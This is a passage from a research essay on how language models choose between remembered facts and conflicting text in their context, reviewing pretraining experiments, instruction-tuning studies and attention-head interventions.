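When a page with an error rate $p$ of 1% conflicts with a fact that the model recalls with 99.9% reliability, the model's memory is about ten times as likely to be right as the page. If the model recalls the fact with 90% reliability, the page is eleven times as likely to be right. A model that minimises its loss on slightly unreliable text should therefore follow memory for the facts it recalls most reliably and the page for the rest. If $p$ is zero, the odds that memory is right are zero, so a model trained on perfectly consistent text should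 always follow the page.

### An experiment with controlled errors

Kim and colleagues, who made the argument about a ceiling on copying, tested this with their artificial biographies in a study that appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026. They trained small eight-layer models from scratch on texts about 50,000 invented people, each with a birth date, one of 200 birth cities, one of 200 universities and one of 100 majors. They worded the training texts, test contexts and test questions differently so that a model could not succeed by repeating a memorised sentence. They kept another 50,000 people out of training to test copying.

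In one version of the corpus, each document had a single paragraph per person. In the other, each document had two differently worded paragraphs about each of three people, in shuffled order. If the paragraphs about different people were not mixed together, a model could repeat the last city it had seen without checking whose city it was.

Models trained on single paragraphs learned to recall but not to copy, so they followed memory in every conflict. Models trained on repeated paragraphs learned to copy first and then to recall. When Kim and colleagues gave these models a false value for a person from the training set, the models consistently followed the context, even though they gave the right answer an average probability of 0.998 without any context. The odds formula predicts this result for text without errors.

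The team then replaced some values in the earlier paragraph with random alternatives and left the later paragraph correct. When only 1% of these values were wrong, the models first followed the context, as before, but relied more on memory as their recall improved. They shifted sooner at higher error rates. Both results fit the ceiling argument, since recall has to reach 99% accuracy to beat copying when 1% of values are wrong, but only 90% when 10% are. By the end of training with 1% errors, the models gave the right answer an average probability of 0.997 without context, which is above the 0.99 ceiling on copying.

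As the errors moved the models towards memory, the models also became worse at copying facts about people they had never seen in training. At 1% errors, their accuracy on these people ended at 31.5%. At the point where the model had to answer, its attention had moved from the value in the context to the person's name, as if it were retrieving a memorized fact. Kim and colleagues suggest that the ability decayed because copying had so little remaining use in training.

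Making some people much more common than others prevented the decay. In the first corpora, every person appeared about equally often. In a Zipfian corpus, a person's frequency is inversely proportional to their rank, so the tenth most common person appears a tenth as often as the most common. The model therefore keeps encountering people it has learned little about, and for them it still has to copy. The table gives the final accuracy on unseen people and the loss of a calibrated copier, calculated with the formula above.

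| Errors in the earlier paragraph | Copier's loss per repeated mention (200 values) | Accuracy on unseen people, equal frequencies | Accuracy on unseen people, Zipfian frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.11 nats | 31.5% | 84.0% |
| 5% | 0.46 nats | 16.8% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 0.85 nats | 14.1% | 57.4% |

The Zipfian models' choices also depended on how common a person was. For the most common 5%, they relied more on memory as training went on, while for the rarest 5% they followed the context throughout. They could sometimes recall a fact about a rare person but still followed the context when it disagreed, which is the right choice if their recall is decent but less reliable than the context. When Kim and colleagues used Zipfian frequencies without any errors, the models mostly followed the context at every level of confidence.

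Kim and colleagues conclude that models learn confidence-dependent choice only when the training text combines repetition within documents, some inconsistency within them, and unequal frequencies. The odds formula suggests why. Repetition gives the model something to copy, inconsistency puts $p$ above zero, and unequal frequencies make $r$ differ between facts. The amounts also matter, since models never learned to recall facts when the frequency distribution was much steeper. They also failed when the number of people rose from 50,000 to 100,000 or 200,000, presumably because each person then appeared less often.

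This is the best evidence for premise 2, because changing the training text changed how the models chose between sources. It also shows that even rare conflicts can have this effect, at least in this setting.

### From artificial biographies to web text

Kim and colleagues assume that web text has the required inconsistency but do not measure it. The lowest nonzero error rate they tested was 1%. If the real rate were 0.1%, then by the ceiling argument a model would have to recall a fact with more than 99.9% accuracy before memory became the more accurate source.

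The artificial errors also differ from natural ones in ways that affect what a model learns. The error was always in the earlier paragraph, and the later one always returned to the truth. So whenever the context contradicted a correct memory, the model could predict the later mention from memory but not by copying. On the web, an author who mistakenly believes that Reyes was born in Lima will probably write Lima both times. In that case, as in fiction, a model that remembers the correct city has to copy the first mention to predict the second.

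The quantity $p$ is therefore the share of first mentions that a later mention in the same window contradicts, not the share of false statements in the corpus. A corpus full of falsehoods could still have a $p$ close to zero if its authors are consistently wrong. Training on it would reward the model for repeating what the context says, even about facts it has learned well. Premise 2 supports a habit of falling back on memory only if slips and corrections, after which the text returns to the usual answer, are common enough to outweigh the consistent errors and the fiction.

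Natural slips are also less random than artificial ones. Many of the numerical contradictions in Wikipedia were off by exactly one. If a wrong value is nearly always one of two near misses, a copier that has learned this loses about 0.06 nats per repeated mention at a 1% error rate, compared with 0.11 when any of 199 values could appear. Nearly every sentence in the artificial corpus also states a fact that the document repeats, while most sentences on the web don't. The training signal from conflicts is therefore a much smaller part of the total loss on web text. Real models are trained on far more text, which may compensate.

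Kim and colleagues tested whether real models develop in the same way, using checkpoints (copies saved during pretraining) of the Pythia models. They asked for the capitals of real countries, with and without a false capital in the prompt, and for the capitals of 100 invented countries, which the prompt supplied. The 6.9-billion-parameter model learned to copy capitals from the prompt before it learned to recall them from memory. When the two conflicted, it first favoured the prompt and later shifted towards memory, but it stayed good at copying the invented capitals. Smaller Pythia models also shifted towards memory, though less far, and OLMo-7B, another model with public checkpoints, behaved similarly.

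These results match the artificial experiment with errors, but they can't show that errors were the cause, because nobody varied the errors in Pythia's training text. Even without training on conflicts, recall of capitals might become strong enough to outscore copying. The artificial models trained without errors are some evidence against this explanation, since they recalled facts almost perfectly and still followed the context. But they were tiny, and their corpus contained nothing else that might have taught them to discount a statement. A stronger test would be to pretrain two otherwise identical models on the same web text, but with contradictions within documents removed from one model's copy.

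### Conflicts between documents

When two disagreeing documents fall in different context windows, the model cannot copy from one while predicting the other. For example, some pages say Mother Teresa was born on 26 August and others say 27 August. Training on each page shifts the weights towards that page's date. If the model can't tell from the surrounding text which kind of page it is reading, its average loss is lowest when its probabilities match the frequencies of the two dates. If nine pages in ten give the 26th, it should give the 26th a probability of 0.9. The model learns both dates this way, but it gets no practice in choosing between a date it remembers and one given in its context.

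Conflicts between documents can still affect arbitration indirectly by lowering $r$. If pages contradict themselves 1% of the time, the odds formula implies that a model that assigns only 90% probability to a date should usually follow the page in its context. These conflicts would therefore make a model follow its context more often, whereas the errors within documents in Kim's experiment made it do so less often.

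Training might also favour true answers over false ones that are equally common. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training models on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. He compared the probability of the correct solution with the total probability of every wrong solution that his error generator could have produced, so a model that only matched frequencies would give the correct solution 50%. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave it 59.0%, and smaller models showed no preference for it on this corpus. When one false rule produced all the errors for a type of problem, models of every size showed no preference for the truth in the main experiments, although the correct solution got 55.6% against one rule that corrupted only the first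 multiplication. The models were small and the text was artificial, but the results suggest that training only weakly filters out random errors and does almost nothing to filter out consistent ones.

*Where Knowledge Collides* examines how a language model represents conflicting facts internally. In the main experiment, the researchers continued the pretraining of GPT-2 XL on short biographies of invented people, 1,000 of whom had two biographies that disagreed about a university or an employer. They trained a second copy without the conflicting versions. When the models were given a question about one of these people, both models' predictions became steadily more certain through the middle layers. In the last eight or so of the 48 layers, the predictions of the model trained on conflicting biographies became less certain again, as probability moved to competing answers. The researchers found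 no evidence of a single circuit for handling conflict, and suggest that separate circuits may store the competing facts. This is roughly what one would expect, since training rewards the model for predicting each answer in its own document and never requires it to compare them. The researchers' interventions on the model's internals worked markedly less well for real disputed facts than for invented ones, so the findings may not fully apply to conflicts in web text.

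### Packing related documents together

Whether a conflict falls within a window also depends on how developers fill the window. Most web documents are too short to fill one alone, so developers join several. *In-Context Pretraining* (Shi, Min and colleagues, 2023) used windows of 8,192 tokens and cites an estimate that fewer than 5% of documents in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, are longer than 2,000 tokens. The standard method at the time joined documents at random, so a page about Mother Teresa might follow a recipe and a software manual, neither of which would help the model predict her birth date.

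Shi and colleagues put related documents together instead. They used a retrieval model to find the ten documents most similar to each one, then ordered the collection so that each document appeared once and was followed by a similar one where possible. They then cut this sequence into windows. Only the order of the documents changed, but this can bring conflicting documents into the same window. If the two pages about Mother Teresa end up in the same window, the model has the first date available when it predicts the second.

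Packing produces a different pattern of errors from Kim's corpus, because the page with the mistake is as likely to come second as first. Suppose each page independently has a 3% chance of giving a wrong value. A model with perfect recall predicts the second page's value correctly 97% of the time. A model that copies the first page's value is right about 94% of the time, when both pages are correct or, rarely, make the same mistake. Recall is still the better guide for well-known facts. But web pages often copy from each other, and when they share a mistake, training rewards a model for copying it.

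Shi and colleagues trained models of up to seven billion parameters in this way and tested the largest on two sets of conflict prompts. NQ-Swap changes the names in passages that answer a question, and MemoTrap contains instructions to give a familiar saying an unfamiliar ending. The share of answers that followed the prompt rose from 39.6% with random packing to 45.8% with related packing on NQ-Swap, and from 48.4% to 56.2% on MemoTrap. Overall, related packing made the model follow its context more, whatever conflicts it brought together.

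One explanation is that related pages mostly agree, so copying from one usually helps the model predict the next. Near-duplicates are the extreme case, and Shi and colleagues removed them because a model might learn only to copy from the previous document. But the packed model also improved at ordinary reading comprehension, so it may just have become better at using long contexts. The team did not count the contradictions in their windows, which makes it hard to separate the two explanations. Packing has no such effect if a developer blocks attention between documents in the same window, because the model then can't use the first page to predict the second.

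### How instruction tuning changes arbitration

Developers usually train a pretrained model further before releasing it. In instruction tuning, they use requests paired with good responses. Some requests include a text, such as an article to summarise, and the good response normally relies on it. The model therefore learns from a new distribution, in which the balance between copying and recall may be quite different from that of the web.

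Kim and colleagues tuned Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B on Tulu, a collection of instruction data, and repeated the capitals test. Before tuning, Pythia gave the remembered capital in 87% of conflicts and the false one from the prompt in 5%. After tuning, it gave the remembered capital in 18% and the false one in 78%. OLMo's share of remembered answers fell from 55% to 21%.

They could also produce such changes deliberately in their artificial models. They took a model that had learned to follow confident memories and trained it for 500 steps on error-free data about 1,000 people, after which it followed memory less. A model pretrained without errors began to follow memory for facts it was confident about after they tuned it on data with errors. So a short period of later training can undo or create the habit attributed to pretraining.

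However, studies of newer models have found that tuning makes them rely more on memory. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models, which have only been pretrained, with the instruction-tuned versions that their developers released. The researchers gave the models a false claim, either in one short sentence or in a longer passage with supporting detail. The table shows how often the models gave the false answer.

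| Model | One sentence: base | One sentence: tuned | Passage: base | Passage: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models from three families in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, using false statements in 19 styles, including appeals to authority and sarcasm. Tuning made the models much more likely to reject a bare false statement, but it made little difference when the same falsehood came in a coherent passage, except in Qwen. Tuned models also tended to follow the context less than base models.

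Several differences could explain why these results are the opposite of Kim's. Before tuning, Kim's models strongly preferred memory, while those of Pandere and colleagues mostly followed the prompt, so tuning had more room to move Kim's models toward the prompt and the others toward memory. The prompts also differed, which could well explain the results, given the earlier finding that small changes of wording can shift them by tens of percentage points. Kim and colleagues also tuned their models on one public dataset, whereas the companies behind Llama, Qwen and Gemma probably used much more varied data and further kinds of training.

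When tuning stops may also matter. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) repeatedly tested Llama2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B while tuning them on each of three instruction datasets. In every combination, the models first followed the context more and then less. When they tuned Llama2-7B on Tulu, for example, the share of conflict prompts on which it followed the context rose from 30% to about 60%, then fell to around 35%, so comparing the model only before and after tuning would show just a small change. On one of the tests, the peak came well before the model had finished one pass through the data, and scores on standard benchmarks kept improving long after the decline had begun.

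Goyal and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing the examples that include a context into two kinds. In one, the context supplies something the model could not know, such as which instrument a stranger called Emmy played. In the other, it repeats something the model already knows, such as that Einstein played the violin. At the start of tuning, the model does badly on examples like Emmy's, so they dominate the weight updates and the model learns to use the context. Once it has, those examples produce little loss and the Einstein examples dominate instead. The model can reduce its loss on these further by also using its memory, which shifts it away from the context. The team derived this sequence mathematically for a one-layer model under simplifying assumptions.

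Goyal and colleagues also tested simpler explanations. The decline remained when they removed facts that overlapped between the tuning data and the tests, so the models had not just memorised new answers. It also remained when they kept only the examples that depended on a context, about 30% of Alpaca, one of the datasets, so a shortage of such examples can't be the whole cause. Adding questions with deliberately false contexts made models follow the context more on similar questions, but not in other kinds of conflict.

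This mechanism complicates premise 2, because the model's behaviour in conflicts changed as a result of the Einstein examples, in which memory and context agreed. Agreement had the opposite effect in Kim's error-free corpus, where the models always followed the context. This may be because Kim's models learned to copy before they learned to recall, whereas Goyal's models already had many facts from the web in their weights when tuning began. A model can therefore acquire a definite habit for handling conflicts without training on any, so such a habit is not evidence that the training text contained conflicts.

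Other work supports the view that the mix of tuning data matters. Lee, Yoon and colleagues, in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, found that models tuned on examples with a context relied less on memory and more on the text provided. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) reports that, for the Qwen3 models, more context during tuning improved accuracy when the context at test time was helpful, but generally reduced it when the context was missing or contradicted the correct answer. Many common datasets may instead make models rely less on the text provided. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, found that tuned models became worse at using information from the user's text when the prompt was in the chat format. They also report that instructions depending on earlier context were rare in all three datasets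 they examined.

Kim and colleagues traced the confidence-dependent choice between sources to pretraining, but it can be hard to see in current commercial models. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five models about 450 facts, using Wikipedia page views to estimate how well known each fact was. When a false sentence preceded the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%, and how well known the fact was made little difference in any model except Llama 4 Maverick. When the models answered the question before seeing the false sentence, Claude's rate fell to 85.1%, and all five models followed the false sentence less often for well-known facts than for obscure ones. But the model's own answer was then in the context too, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of memory. The models also may not have known some of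 the obscure facts, in which case they had no memory that conflicted with the false sentence.

The small tuned models in Pandere's study rejected most one-sentence falsehoods, while these much larger models accepted nearly all of those they were given. The facts and prompts also differed, so the comparison doesn't show that size or tuning caused the difference. Because the results vary so much, it is risky to treat any single figure as the lasting effect of conflicts in pretraining text.

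Pretraining may still create the components a model uses to choose between sources. Pandere and colleagues looked for the attention heads that most affected whether a model gave the remembered answer or the false one in the context. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. The most important heads were largely the same in the base and tuned versions of each model. Suppressing the five heads that most favoured the context made all three base models follow it much less, by 83 percentage points in Gemma, while suppressing random heads in the later layers changed little. Tuning seems to have changed how strongly these heads act rather than replaced them. Researchers can therefore expect to find much the same heads in a base model and its tuned version, but they can't infer from the base model which source the tuned one will follow.

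## What natural conflicts leave undetermined about a model's pathways

Suppose pretraining text contains many conflicts, and models learn from them how to choose between claims. We still wouldn't know which cue a model uses to choose, so we couldn't predict what it would do in a conflict prompt with different cues (premise 3). We also wouldn't know how it combines recall and copying when its sources agree (premise 4).

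### Cues that select the same answer

A news report might read: "Witnesses said that three people had been hurt in the crash. The hospital later confirmed that it was treating five." If the report mentions the number again, it will probably be five. That number came later, corrects the earlier one, and has a better source. A model could rely on any one of these cues and predict the next mention equally well. If the cues select the same answer on every training example, they are coextensive, and training can't separate them because the loss is the same whichever one the model uses.

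A conflict prompt can easily separate recency from source: "The hospital confirmed that it was treating five people. A passer-by later posted that three had been hurt. How many people were hurt?" Going by recency gives three, while going by source gives five. A model trained only on reports where recency and source give the same answer has seen many conflicts, but that training doesn't determine its answer here.

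In the preprint *Shortcut Before Circuit*, Liao and Liang (2026) built an artificial language in which two cues always apply to the same cases. Each document is a list of 45 to 55 statements that assign values to attributes of things, followed by a query. With ordinary words in place of the arbitrary tokens, part of a document might read "the door is red, the door is red, the lamp is small, the door is red, the door is blue, the chair is light", followed by a query for the colour of the door. The correct answer is always the latest value, here blue. Every document has new assignments, so the model can't memorise any answers, and all the conflicts are between claims in the same window.

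The generator normally repeats the outdated value several times but gives the current value only once. The latest value is therefore also the rarest. If $t(v)$ is the position of the last statement that gives the queried attribute the value $v$, and $n(v)$ is the number of statements that do so, then in every document

$$\arg\max_v t(v) = \arg\min_v n(v)$$

with any tie in $n(v)$ going to the more recent value. A model that looks for the latest value and one that looks for the rarest give the same answers throughout training.

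To separate the two cues, Liao and Liang edited the documents after training. They kept the first "red" and changed the others to "blue", so that red appeared once and blue three times. The last statement about the door was unchanged, so the correct answer was still blue, and the document stayed the same length. A model that relies on recency would still answer blue, but one that relies on rarity would now answer red.

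They then recorded the share of 400 documents in which the edit raised the odds of red relative to blue. A share near 1 means the model favours rare values, and a share near 0 means it favours repeated ones. The number of copies would have little effect on a model that used only recency, so its share should be near 0.5.

Liao and Liang trained transformers with 26 million parameters in 25 settings, combining five levels of repetition with five typical distances between the last assignment and the query. They used three random seeds per setting, and all 75 models reached an accuracy of at least 0.999 on ordinary documents. But in 13 of the 25 settings, the share differed by more than 0.3 between seeds. In one setting the three models scored 0.098, 0.477 and 0.977, differences much larger than the sampling error of about 0.025 from 400 documents. In that setting, extra copies usually raised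 a value's odds in one model, usually lowered them in another, and had no consistent effect in the third.

The share could also change within a single training run. One model's share rose from 0.34 at step 10,000 to 0.86 at step 12,000 while its accuracy stayed at 1.000. Doubling the training schedule, with the same seed and data, moved another model's share by as much as 0.55.

The data did determine when the models learned to retrieve the right statement, but Liao and Liang conclude that it did not determine which mechanism they learned. Before learning to retrieve it, many models used a shortcut, copying whatever value stood at a fixed distance from the end of the document. If the last assignment comes one, two or three statements before the query with equal probability, this shortcut is right a third of the time, and the models that Liao and Liang checked in such settings levelled off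 at almost exactly that accuracy. Accuracy then jumped as they learned to find the statements about the queried attribute. This jump came after an average of 4,220 to 6,100 steps, depending on the seed, with three copies of the outdated value, and after 740 to 1,180 steps with eight copies.

This conclusion is slightly too strong. The share, averaged over all models at each level of repetition, rose from 0.48 with three copies to 0.96 with twelve, then fell to 0.88 with sixteen. The data therefore made some outcomes more likely, but knowing the data wasn't enough to predict what a particular model would do.

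Coextensive cues don't always lead to such varied results. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small models to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model can do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. Both rules fit every training question, but they give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". When Qin and colleagues trained 50 models on questions alone, none learned the main-clause rule. Something about the architecture or the training procedure must have favoured the alternative.

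They could change this without adding any question that separated the rules. When the models also had to copy out statements with a clause in the middle, like the one about the unicorn who doesn't sing, they strongly favoured the main-clause rule. With certain mixtures of statements to copy, some models settled on one rule and some on the other, depending on the seed, among those that settled on a rule at all. All models answered questions like those in training perfectly.

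This gives some support to the reply from web text, because it shows that text without any relevant conflict can influence which rule a model learns. But where the choice of rule depends on the random seed or the architecture, the worry that Hase and colleagues raised still applies, because the response to the conflict prompt then reflects those factors even though the model has seen a great many conflicts.

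### Whether rare exceptions settle the choice of cue

The best reply is that cues in natural text are correlated but don't always agree. Sometimes the later report is the rumour, and sometimes an article repeats the correct figure five times and mentions the old one once. Liao and Liang assert that such cues rarely disagree in natural data, but they don't measure how often this happens. Even rare exceptions may be enough, as errors in 1% of first mentions were in Kim and colleagues' experiments.

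Suppose that recency and source select different claims in a share $d$ of conflicts, and that the better source is always right. The average loss per query of a calibrated model that uses only recency then follows the same formula as that of a calibrated copier on pages with errors. With two possible answers, the loss is 0.056 nats if $d$ is 1% and 0.008 nats if it is 0.1%, while a model that uses source has no loss. The difference is small, but it would be zero if the two cues always selected the same claim. Suppose also that one token in 100,000 requires a choice between two claims. A corpus of ten trillion tokens would then contain 100 million such choices, and recency and source would disagree in 100,000 of them even at the lower rate. These figures are invented, but they make it plausible that training settles the choice between common cues like recency and source.

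But if the later claim is right in half of the exceptions and the better-sourced claim in the other half, training on them does not favour reliance on either cue. The exceptions may also have features that distinguish them from other passages. For example, reports of rumours often contain words like "allegedly", so a model could learn to discount later claims in passages with such words and continue to rely on recency elsewhere.

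There are also many more than two cues. If each of $k$ cues favors one of two claims, the cues can split between the claims in $2^{k-1}$ ways, which is 8 for four cues and 512 for ten. Nearly all the cues probably agree in most natural conflicts, so only a few of these splits are common. Rare exceptions might determine how the model responds when recency and source disagree, but leave its response to other splits undetermined. Whether training determined the response to a conflict prompt therefore depends on how the cues split in that prompt.

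An experiment could show how many exceptions are needed. *Does Vision Accelerate Hierarchical Generalization in Neural Language Learners?* (2023) describes a suitable design for the question-forming problem, in which otherwise ambiguous training data includes a controlled proportion of sentences that distinguish the two rules. Liao and Liang have no comparable condition, since recency and rarity coincide in all 25 of their settings. They also studied only tiny models and one artificial language. They argue that larger models and natural text would change which cues coincide, but not what happens when they do. This is reasonable, but it leaves open how often the problem arises in practice.

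### Two models that conflict prompts cannot separate

Premise 4 faces the problem of the two models that both answer "London" but use their pathways differently when the sources agree. Compare the Poland prompt with a version that begins "The capital of Poland is Warsaw," and suppose that each pathway adds units to the score of the city it selects. Model A always adds 3 units from memory and 4 from the context. Model B adds 7 units from memory and none from the context when the sources agree, but adds the same amounts as Model A when they disagree.

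| Input | Scores in Model A | Scores in Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sources disagree | Warsaw 3, London 4 | Warsaw 3, London 4 |
| Sources agree | Warsaw 7 | Warsaw 7 |
| Sources agree, context pathway removed | Warsaw 3 | Warsaw 7 |
| Sources agree, memory pathway removed | Warsaw 4 | Warsaw 0 |

The models produce identical outputs on both kinds of input, so neither training on natural conflicts nor training on agreeing text helps to decide between them. When memory and context both give Warsaw, recall and copying give the same answer, and the loss is the same for any mixture of the two that produces the same score.

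Model A is arguably simpler and therefore more likely. Model B has to detect whether its sources disagree before it can combine them, and training on text whose sources agree doesn't reward that extra work. A theoretical result in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) gives this argument some support. The paper analyses a two-layer transformer that learns one task requiring recall and another requiring copying, with no conflicts in the training data. Under simplifying assumptions, it shows that training can produce an attention head that serves both tasks. If a later input calls for recall and copying at once, the output depends on which learned association is stronger. In this toy model, the conflict reveals association strengths that also operate on ordinary inputs.

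If real models work this way, premise 4 may well be true, but for reasons unrelated to disagreement on the web. The toy model didn't need conflicts in its training data. Training on conflicts could even make premise 4 less likely to hold, since it might reward a special response to disagreement, like Model B's.

### The intervention that would separate them

To tell the two models apart, researchers would have to remove the context pathway while the model processes an agreeing prompt. They could do this with an attention knockout, which stops the position that predicts the answer from attending to the word "Warsaw" in the context. Model A's score for Warsaw would then fall to 3, while Model B's would stay at 7. Deleting the sentence from the prompt would be a different test, because the model would no longer have two agreeing sources.

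Asking the model which source it used would not settle the question either. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) raises the possibility that a model replies by checking whether its original answer fits its stored knowledge, rather than by using any record of how it produced that answer.

Researchers should measure the effect of the knockout in scores or log odds, not just in probabilities. If Warsaw scores 7 and its only rival scores 0, Warsaw's probability is 0.999. A knockout that cuts Warsaw's score to 3 removes more than half of its support but lowers its probability only to 0.953.

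The off-distribution objection also applies to the intervention. Setting part of a network's output to zero can put the rest of the network in a state that never occurred in training. A milder alternative is to replace that output with the one from a similar prompt whose context mentions Poland but not its capital. Other components may also compensate for the missing one, as Li and colleagues note from earlier research. If Warsaw's score stays at 7, the model might be using memory alone, as Model B does, or its memory pathway might have taken over only after the context pathway was removed. Measuring how much each pathway contributes before the knockout would help distinguish these cases.

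Researchers also need to know which components belong to which pathway. They could start with the prompts that test recall or copying alone. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) similarly recommends combining experiments that force a model to use a known source with interventions on its internals. But this approach works only if the components do the same job in agreeing prompts as in the prompts used to identify them.

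### Attention heads that change roles

*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* proposed that some attention heads promote the remembered answer and others promote the answer in the context. Li and colleagues tested whether heads keep these roles, mainly using Gemma-2b, a small model from Google, and questions about capitals. Their clean prompt was "The name of the capital city of France is". The substitution prompt first stated in one sentence that the capital was Beijing. The coherent-conflict prompt began with a paragraph about Beijing as the capital of France. They used only capitals that the model named correctly when given the clean prompt.

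In each layer, they set the output of the attention module, the MLP (the layer's other main component) or both to zero, and measured how the probability of the correct capital changed. Nearly every removal lowered it on clean prompts, and nearly every removal raised it on coherent-conflict prompts. The effects on substitution prompts were mixed. Removing the attention module raised the probability on all three kinds of prompt in only six of the 26 layers. Removing the MLP did so in one layer, and removing both did so in none.

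Some of this pattern may only reflect how far the probability of the correct capital could move. It was already high on clean prompts, so damage to the model would mostly lower it. On coherent conflicts it averaged about 0.03, so it could hardly fall.

The results for individual heads are harder to explain this way. Li and colleagues selected the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the false capital in substitution prompts, then removed the same heads in coherent conflicts. The table gives the change in the probability of the false capital.

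| Layer and head | Substitution | Coherent conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| 15, 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| 9, 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| 13, 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

The last two heads worked against the false capital when it came in a single sentence, but supported it when it came in a paragraph. (The paper calls all four "context heads", which is confusing, since removing them during substitution prompts helped the answer in the context.) These reversals are too large to be explained only by the heads having been chosen for their large effects on one kind of prompt, though heads chosen that way will often have smaller effects on another.

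The effects of removing heads were also not additive. In coherent conflicts, removing the most helpful head raised the probability of the correct capital from 0.03 to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14.

Some heads kept the same role. Li and colleagues also selected heads whose effects had a consistent direction across all three kinds of prompt, recorded their outputs in one run of the model, and added scaled versions of those outputs in a second run. Across six kinds of fact, this raised Gemma's average accuracy from 11% to 75% on substitution prompts and from 0.2% to 73% on coherent conflicts, even though they had selected the heads using capitals alone. So some components seem to be stable, but researchers have to check this rather than assume it.

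The experiment doesn't test premise 4 directly, because the clean prompts contain no context. A direct test would need a fourth kind of prompt, in which the first sentence correctly gives the capital as Paris. The results do show that a head's role in one kind of conflict can be a poor guide to its role in another, so it is risky to assume that its role stays the same when there is no conflict.

### Existing evidence on agreeing inputs

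Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024) came closer to the necessary experiment in *From RAGs to rich parameters*. They gave Llama-2 7B and the smaller Phi-2 1,209 factual queries with passages that contained the expected answer. Blocking attention from the final position to the query's subject, which is normally important for recall, lowered the probability of the answer by less than 5%. Blocking attention from the final position to the answer in the passage lowered it by up to 20% in Llama-2 and 25% in Phi-2. Wadhwa and colleagues conclude that the models relied mainly on the context and only minimally on memory.

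If these figures are right, they count against a pure version of Model B, in which blocking the answer in the context would change nothing. But they don't show that memory contributed little. In Model A, removing the memory pathway would lower Warsaw's probability only from 0.999 to 0.982, even though memory supplied 3 of the 7 units. Recall could also work through a mention of the subject in the passage, which this knockout would not block. *Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ghosh, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2024), a short follow-up by an overlapping team, gives the 20% and 25% figures for a different test, blocking the subject when there is no passage. Only the figure of less than 5% is the same in both accounts.

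Comparing a model's outputs on agreeing and conflicting prompts is not enough to determine its pathways. In *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, Farahani and Johansson (2024) chose questions that the model ATLAS answered correctly both with and without a context. They then replaced the correct answer in the context with a false one and measured how far the log odds moved towards it. This is a good measure of how much the false answer affects the output, but it would not distinguish Model A from Model B, since both would move by 8 units, from 7 in favour of Warsaw to 1 in favour of London.

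One of Farahani and Johansson's examples is nonetheless hard to reconcile with simple addition. ATLAS gave Stockholm a probability of 0.84 as the capital of Sweden when the context named Stockholm, but gave Milan 0.95 when the context named Milan. If memory and context always added up as in Model A, Stockholm should have had the higher probability because both supported it. A single example can't establish much, and the model may have divided its probability between different ways of writing the correct answer.

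Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025) provide more evidence for something like Model B in *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*. They studied the internal states of instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral. Earlier work had used conflicts to find a single direction in a model's internal state that controls whether it follows memory or context. Islam and colleagues found that one direction could not separate the contributions of the two sources across different kinds of input, so they fitted two directions, one for each source. A single measure of which source is ahead can't recover both contributions, since contributions of 3 and 4 differ by the same amount as contributions of 6 and 7. With two directions, the answers aligned more with the context direction on conflicting examples and more with the memory direction on supportive examples,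 where both sources gave the same answer.

We would expect this under Model B, but the comparison is mostly between datasets. The conflicting examples came largely from two collections of false passages, and the supportive ones from questions about common sense and multi-step reasoning, so the type of question could explain the difference just as well as agreement could. Islam and colleagues also controlled the answers by changing the model's state along the two directions. But *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) points out that an intervention can change which source a model follows without showing that the unedited model uses the same representation to choose.

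*Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) describes classifiers that read a model's internal state and predict whether its output came from context or memory. The classifiers did not need explicit conflicts to learn this, and they worked well on kinds of conflict they had not seen. The model may therefore represent the source of an answer similarly whether or not context and memory conflict, but it could still weight the two sources differently when they do.

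Wadhwa and colleagues found that models relied heavily on context when the sources agreed, while Islam and colleagues found a shift towards memory. They used different models, questions and measures, so neither result refutes the other. A more decisive experiment would apply the same knockouts to the same facts in the same model, once with the correct answer in the context and once with a false one, and compare each pathway's contribution in log odds.

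## How a model's choice varies with the form of the conflict

According to premise 3, a model handles conflict prompts using the arbitration it practised on natural text. If so, changes to a prompt that would be irrelevant in ordinary text should have little effect on the answer. For example, adding a paragraph about plant cells should not affect which city a model names as the capital of Poland. Changes that matter in ordinary text, such as denying a claim instead of asserting it, should affect the answer.

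### The capitals test on 31 models

In 2023, Yu and colleagues tried the Poland prompt and its equivalents for other countries on GPT-2 and Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. The models gave the remembered capital more often when either the country or the false city was common in the training text. But the team used only one question wording and one kind of fact.

Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 on 31 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families, with up to 32 billion parameters. They paired 218 countries with the capitals of other countries to make 47,299 prompts. They also tested five other relations: athletes' sports, book authors, company headquarters, company founders, and official languages.

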